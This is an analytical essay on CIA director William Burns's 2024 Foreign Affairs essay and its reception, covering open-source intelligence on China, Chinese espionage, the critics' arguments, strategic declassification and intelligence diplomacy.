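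Yet Victor thinks a "massive amount" of open-source material on China is still available, and that American intelligence almost certainly makes too little use of it. Analysts had far less in Mao's time, when the CIA relied on refugees reaching Hong Kong and on smuggled newspapers. Most of the study's remedies are unglamorous, such as regular training and saving web pages before censors delete them. AI could help by spotting changes of wording in official speeches, though in 2024 Victor did not think it could replace an expert's sense of context.

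The study also suggests that public sources help analysts judge intentions as well as count missiles. Victor distinguishes secrets, such as war plans, from "mysteries", which have no concrete answer for a spy to steal. The intentions of China's leaders are usually mysteries, and open sources usually supply the basic evidence for judging them. If that is right, the restrictions damage the kind of assessment for which Burns most wants human sources. A recruited official might fill some of the gap, but analysts would have less public material to check the official's account against.

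Analysts can also lose access to a public source by citing it. In 2023 two Washington think tanks cited Chinese sources in work on security risks, and Beijing then restricted access to those sources. Victor suggests that intelligence agencies should consider protecting some public sources as they protect secret ones. That would mean more secrecy, while Burns wants officials to resist the "reflexive urge to keep everything classified". War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and strategy, reports that China's internet regulator added to the restrictions in February 2025 with new rules to control online information about the Chinese military.

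### Collection and technology theft up to 2026

Burns has called technology the main arena of competition with China, and the CIA's most specific recent claim about its output concerns technology. In his April 2026 speech, deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had doubled its technology-related foreign intelligence reporting. According to Defense One, a news site that covers the military, these reports help track how China and other adversaries use AI and other advanced technologies, and can cover subjects such as semiconductors, cloud computing and research. The number of reports is only a slightly better measure of results than a budget, since the increase could come from better sources or from writing more reports based on the same ones. It is also unclear how many reports there were before the increase, or how many concern China.

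Chinese intelligence has also had successes over the same period. The day after Burns's essay appeared, American officials told Congress that a Chinese military hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of critical infrastructure to prepare for possible sabotage in a conflict. A separate operation, Salt Typhoon, later penetrated American phone companies. Senator Mark Warner called it the worst telecom hack in the nation's history "by far". Burns told NPR that Warner was right to stress how serious it was, and called the operation "pretty sophisticated".

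By 2026, much of the concern in Congress about Chinese espionage was about AI companies. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses before the House Select Committee on China said in June that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The same month, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) cited "significant gaps" in federal counterintelligence when it announced a hearing on how states were protecting themselves.

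This testimony is mainly about defending against theft, a job the CIA shares with the FBI, other agencies and the companies themselves. Thieves could copy files in California even if the CIA had excellent sources in Beijing. A well-placed source in a Chinese service might reveal what that service planned to steal, but continued theft is still weak evidence that the CIA's extra spending on China has failed.

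Better evidence remains secret: whom the agency has recruited, what it has told presidents about China and how often it was right. In public, each side advertises its own successes. Burns said at Aspen that the CIA had made progress rebuilding its network, while China's Ministry of State Security points to its case against John Shing-Wan Leung, whom it calls a "medal-winning spy" for the United States.

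## How commentators received the rest of the essay

Outside China, most news reports on the essay were about Ukraine. VOA's *CIA's Burns*, The Hill's *CIA director* and The Kyiv Independent's *CIA director* (2024) took their headlines from Burns's warning that cutting off American support would be an own goal "of historic proportions." Congress was then holding up about $60 billion in aid because Republicans wanted stricter border controls in return. Arab News' *Kyiv faces tough battle this year, US aid flows vital* (2024) reported that Congress had approved no new money for Ukraine since Republicans took the House in January 2023.

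On the day the essay appeared, Burns briefed House leaders and the House Intelligence Committee at the Capitol on Ukraine and the Middle East. He later told NPR that he had spent hours with the new speaker of the House describing his trips to Ukraine and "what was at stake". In April 2024, Congress approved a package with about $61 billion for Ukraine, as Burns had asked, though it is hard to say whether the essay changed any votes.

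AI was nearly absent from this coverage. VOA, Arab News and The Kyiv Independent did not mention it, and The Hill quoted Burns on the interplay between humans and technology without discussing AI. TASS, the Russian state news agency, led *CIA chief says US no longer holds 'uncontested primacy'* with his admission that the United States had lost that primacy, and quoted the sentence that lists AI among other technologies. The Gaze's *Evolution at the CIA* was an exception, with a headline about whether AI will replace human spies. Burns's prediction was about analysts, however, and The Gaze changed his "won't" to "never".

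Reporters had good reason to leave out AI, since Burns gives it only a few sentences. But the coverage in VOA, Arab News and The Kyiv Independent did not explain that the essay was about changing the CIA.

### Sympathetic readings

Stavros Atlamazoglou, a Greek army veteran, pays more attention to espionage in *The CIA evolves*, published by the military news site Sandboxx. He agrees with Burns that technology both helps and hinders spying, and adds that operations officers are of little use if they can't meet their sources.

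Atlamazoglou concedes that strategic declassification could be called a miserable failure, since Putin invaded anyway, but argues that deterrence was not its only aim. He says allies had heard about the invasion plans beforehand, so the diplomatic groundwork was done when the war began, and more than 40 countries had since committed close to $90 billion in security support. Zegart made a similar case in 2022, crediting the disclosures with helping Washington rally its allies.

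This is plausible, but Atlamazoglou goes too far in writing that "everything began" with declassification. A Guardian reconstruction based on more than 100 interviews, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026), describes how other countries' services did not believe the American and British warnings, though they were detailed and accurate. The invasion itself must have persuaded many of the doubters. The warnings may have helped more afterwards, when governments that had dismissed them had reason to take the next ones seriously.

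Taino sees the essay as a sign that the human spy is back, along with a boom in spy novels. He agrees with Burns that agents in hostile countries remain essential despite cameras and facial recognition. His main example of espionage's renewed importance is that the United States knew in advance about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though that intelligence may not have come mainly from agents.

Foreign Affairs, which published the essay, praised it again in April 2026. *America in a World of Upheaval*, the introduction to the magazine's podcast interview with Burns, describes his claim about a rare "plastic moment" as now "undeniable", citing a major war in Europe, two wars in the Middle East and sharper tension with China, among other things. But the war in Europe had begun almost two years before Burns wrote the essay, and his claim was so broad that many different outcomes would have fit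 it.

### Hostile readings

*CIA director calls China biggest 'threat'*, published on journalist Ben Norton's website Geopolitical Economy Report, argues that Burns strongly implies a new cold war. It notes that he declares the post–Cold War era over and often discusses China and Russia together. This reading is plausible, since Burns also compares the present to the dawn of the Cold War. But he describes "thick economic interdependence" between the United States and China, which had no real parallel in American dealings with the Soviet Union.

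The article's more serious charge concerns a cable Burns wrote in 2008, when he was ambassador to Russia. In the cable, which WikiLeaks later published, he warned that Ukraine's hopes of joining NATO could split the country, perhaps cause a civil war, and force Russia to decide whether to intervene. The 2024 essay attributes the war to Putin's fixation on controlling Ukraine and does not discuss NATO's plans to expand as a possible cause, which is a real omission. But it does not support the article's further claim that the United States "pushed Kiev into war", because Burns had predicted how Russia might react, and Russia still chose to invade.

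On 30 March 2024, the Russian state broadcaster RT published Tarik Cyril Amar's column *How America’s top spymaster sees the world and why it’s so disappointing*. New Kontinent published *The Delusions Of CIA Chief William Burns*, apparently by the former CIA officer Larry Johnson. Both respond to the essay by name and accuse Burns of counting Russia's losses while ignoring its recovery. The charge is partly unfair, since Burns writes that Putin was regenerating arms production with Chinese components. But he gives figures only for the losses, which makes Russia look weaker than it was. A year later he told NPR that Putin had rebuilt Russia's defense industry, at the expense of the wider economy, and that Ukraine faced a "huge manpower challenge". Johnson had stressed both production and manpower in early 2024.

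The critics' forecasts were less accurate. Johnson wrote that Ukraine was already defeated and would soon collapse, and that the $61 billion would change nothing. In April 2026 the war was still going on and Burns still disputed that Ukraine would inevitably lose, according to a summary of his *Foreign Affairs* interview in Rosa Del Mar's *Intelligence Effectiveness Depends On Tradecraft Adaptation, Declassification Discipline, And Partner Sharing* (2026). Amar predicted that Burns would probably lose the fight over aid, but Burns won it within weeks. Amar correctly expected Trump to replace Biden.

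Two of the factual disputes are harder to settle. Burns calls Russia's economy "one-dimensional", and Johnson replies that it is strong in arms manufacturing, grain, oil, gas and rare earths. All of these except arms are commodities, which partly supports Burns. Johnson also cites polls putting Putin's support at about 80 percent. Polls are weak evidence in a country that punishes dissent, but Burns has little better evidence that the war is "quietly corroding" Putin's power, since his main example is a mutiny that failed.

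Amar also makes a good argument about Gaza. Burns calls the Hamas attack "butchery" and the Israeli response an "intense" ground operation, although he mentions the suffering of Palestinian civilians. Amar thinks Washington will lose support in the global South by siding so firmly with Israel. Burns acknowledges the global South's growing influence but does not answer this objection in the essay.

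Much of the rest of the criticism is rhetoric. Amar speculates that Burns wants to be president and compares him to Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who later led the Soviet Union. Johnson calls Burns's plans for the CIA "a childish fantasy". RT also belongs to the Russian government, which is at war with Ukraine and benefits if Western readers conclude that aid to Ukraine is futile.

### Strategic declassification

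Burns's main evidence for strategic declassification is the exposure of Russia's planned pretexts for invading Ukraine. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024), a TIME article, describes how the program works. White House officials who want to release a secret first ask the national security adviser, who at the time approved about two-thirds of requests. Staff then edit the material to hide its source. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where fewer than ten officials handle this work, agrees on the wording with whoever produced the secret, and intelligence officials make the final decision.

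In January 2022, American intelligence learned that Russia was preparing to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine, including film of fake victims. Officials told reporters about the plot on 3 February. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman repeated the allegation. On 18 February an explosion hit Donetsk, and local separatist leaders called on Moscow to intervene. Calabresi reports that the pretext gave Russia no diplomatic cover. White House spokesman John Kirby, one of the program's strongest supporters, says that exposing the pretext gained "at least a week".

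The White House went on to use declassification well beyond Ukraine, with mixed results.

| What the disclosures concerned | What followed |
|---|---|
| Russia's staged pretext (2022) | Russia went ahead, without diplomatic cover |
| Serbian troops massing near Kosovo (2023) | Serbia began to pull back within days |
| North Korean arms for Russia | The transfers continued |
| Iranian arms for the Houthis in Yemen | The support continued |

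The Serbian case looks like the clearest success, but European governments were also pressing Serbia, and Britain sent more troops to Kosovo. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser, also credits disclosures with deterring Russian arms deals with China and Iran. Burns's essay lists Iran among Russia's suppliers, so the disclosures stopped at most some of the Iranian deals. Publicity probably works better against a plan that needs surprise or deniability than against a partnership that both sides are willing to defend.

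Gioe and Morell (2024), both former CIA officers, argue for caution in disclosing intelligence in *Spy and Tell*, published in the next issue of Foreign Affairs (May/June 2024). Michael Morell is a former acting director of the agency. They accept that disclosures will continue, but fear that using intelligence as a policy tool will tempt politicians to use it as a weapon against each other, and that the intelligence agencies will lose their reputation for objectivity. Before a release, they would require the director of national intelligence to certify that the risk to sources is minimal, that the agencies have high confidence in the judgment or specify where they do not, that the information is true, and that the release is reasonably likely to have the intended effect.

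Scott (2024) argues in *The Strategic Disclosure of Intelligence Requires Stronger Guardrails*, published by Lawfare, an online journal on national security law, that these tests are sound but insufficient. He discusses Gioe and Morell and the practice in general, not Burns's essay. Gioe and Morell accept an accurate but incomplete release when the audience is a foreign adversary, but not when it is the American public. Scott objects that, in practice, Americans will also see releases aimed at adversaries.

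Scott's example is the Korean airliner that Soviet pilots shot down in 1983, killing all 269 people aboard. The Reagan administration released intercepts of the pilots while analysts were still translating them. The full translations showed that the Soviets had believed they were tracking an American spy plane. The intercepts were genuine and embarrassed the Kremlin, but the misleading account based on them damaged the credibility of American intelligence.

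Scott would drop the test of effectiveness, because an intelligence chief who certifies that a release will work is judging policy. He is right, but someone still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk to a source. The White House could do that, since it wants the effect. Scott also proposes that presidents ask agencies to inform a wider audience about a topic, rather than ask for particular secrets, and that the director of national intelligence serve a fixed term.

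The danger to sources is harder to reduce with rules. Douglas London, a retired CIA operations officer, points out in Just Security that every release, however carefully edited, shows the target what the Americans are watching. The target's security service then looks for the leak, and an agent it catches may be killed. Even if it finds nobody, it tightens its defenses. Scott thinks that revealing methods does less harm than it used to, because private satellites and other open sources can now do much of what only governments once could, but he does not extend this to human sources. Declassification therefore poses the greatest risk to the sources Burns considers irreplaceable. His essay rules out "recklessly jeopardizing" them but gives no rule for deciding what is reckless. According to Rosa Del Mar, Burns himself was warning by April 2026 that overusing declassification can expose sources.

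Worry about politicization also grew after Burns left office. The Contrarian's *How to burn a spy without saying a name* accuses officials of risking American capabilities "to score political points" through a later declassification, and quotes Senator Mark Warner's warning that it would send "a chilling message" to partners and sources. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence officers are learning from firings and revoked security clearances to keep quiet. Lawfare described the decline of the national intelligence director's office in 2026. Gioe and Morell's safeguards depend on that office, and a certificate from a weak or partisan director would offer little protection.

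### Intelligence diplomacy

London's article, *The Value and Costs of Intelligence Diplomacy* (2024), assesses Burns's record as director without naming the essay. London has practiced intelligence diplomacy alongside Burns. In 2002 Burns, then a diplomat, led secret talks with Libya over the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while London met separately with Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. London and Kusa kept talking after the two sides reached a settlement, and Kusa eventually told him that Libya was willing to give up its weapons of mass destruction. London writes that CIA leaders accused him of making this up. The Libyans then made the same offer to the British, who took it seriously.

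London thinks the practice can work. He credits Burns's trip to Beijing in May 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese spy balloon, with opening the way for the secretary of state's visit a month later. He is less impressed by the first example in Burns's essay, a meeting with the Taliban in Kabul. He reports that it neither extended the deadline for American troops to leave the airport nor improved cooperation on the ground. The talks over hostages and a ceasefire in Gaza, Burns's other main example, were unresolved when both men wrote.

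London's first concern is that when the director travels to deal with a crisis, much of the agency turns to supporting the trip and has less time to steal and analyze secrets. He also reports that friends at the State Department worry that foreign officials will come to prefer the CIA to American ambassadors. The department had larger problems by 2026, when Burns claimed, according to Rosa Del Mar, that about a quarter of its career officers had been removed or pushed out.

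London worries most that an agency that takes part in negotiations has a stake in their outcome and may become less objective about them. His Libyan story complicates this, because CIA leaders misjudged Kusa's offer before they had any stake in it; they were too sure that Libya would never disarm. Staying out of diplomacy does not guarantee good judgment, but a negotiator still has a motive to report that the talks are going well.

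London credits Burns with publicly insisting that his job was to inform policymakers, not to recommend a course of action. That is hard to reconcile with his plea in the essay to keep arming Ukraine. By January 2025 he had visited the country 14 times during the war, partly to reassure its president of American support. His advice on aid may well have been right, but readers could not easily tell how much of it reflected the CIA's assessment and how much reflected his own commitment to Ukraine.
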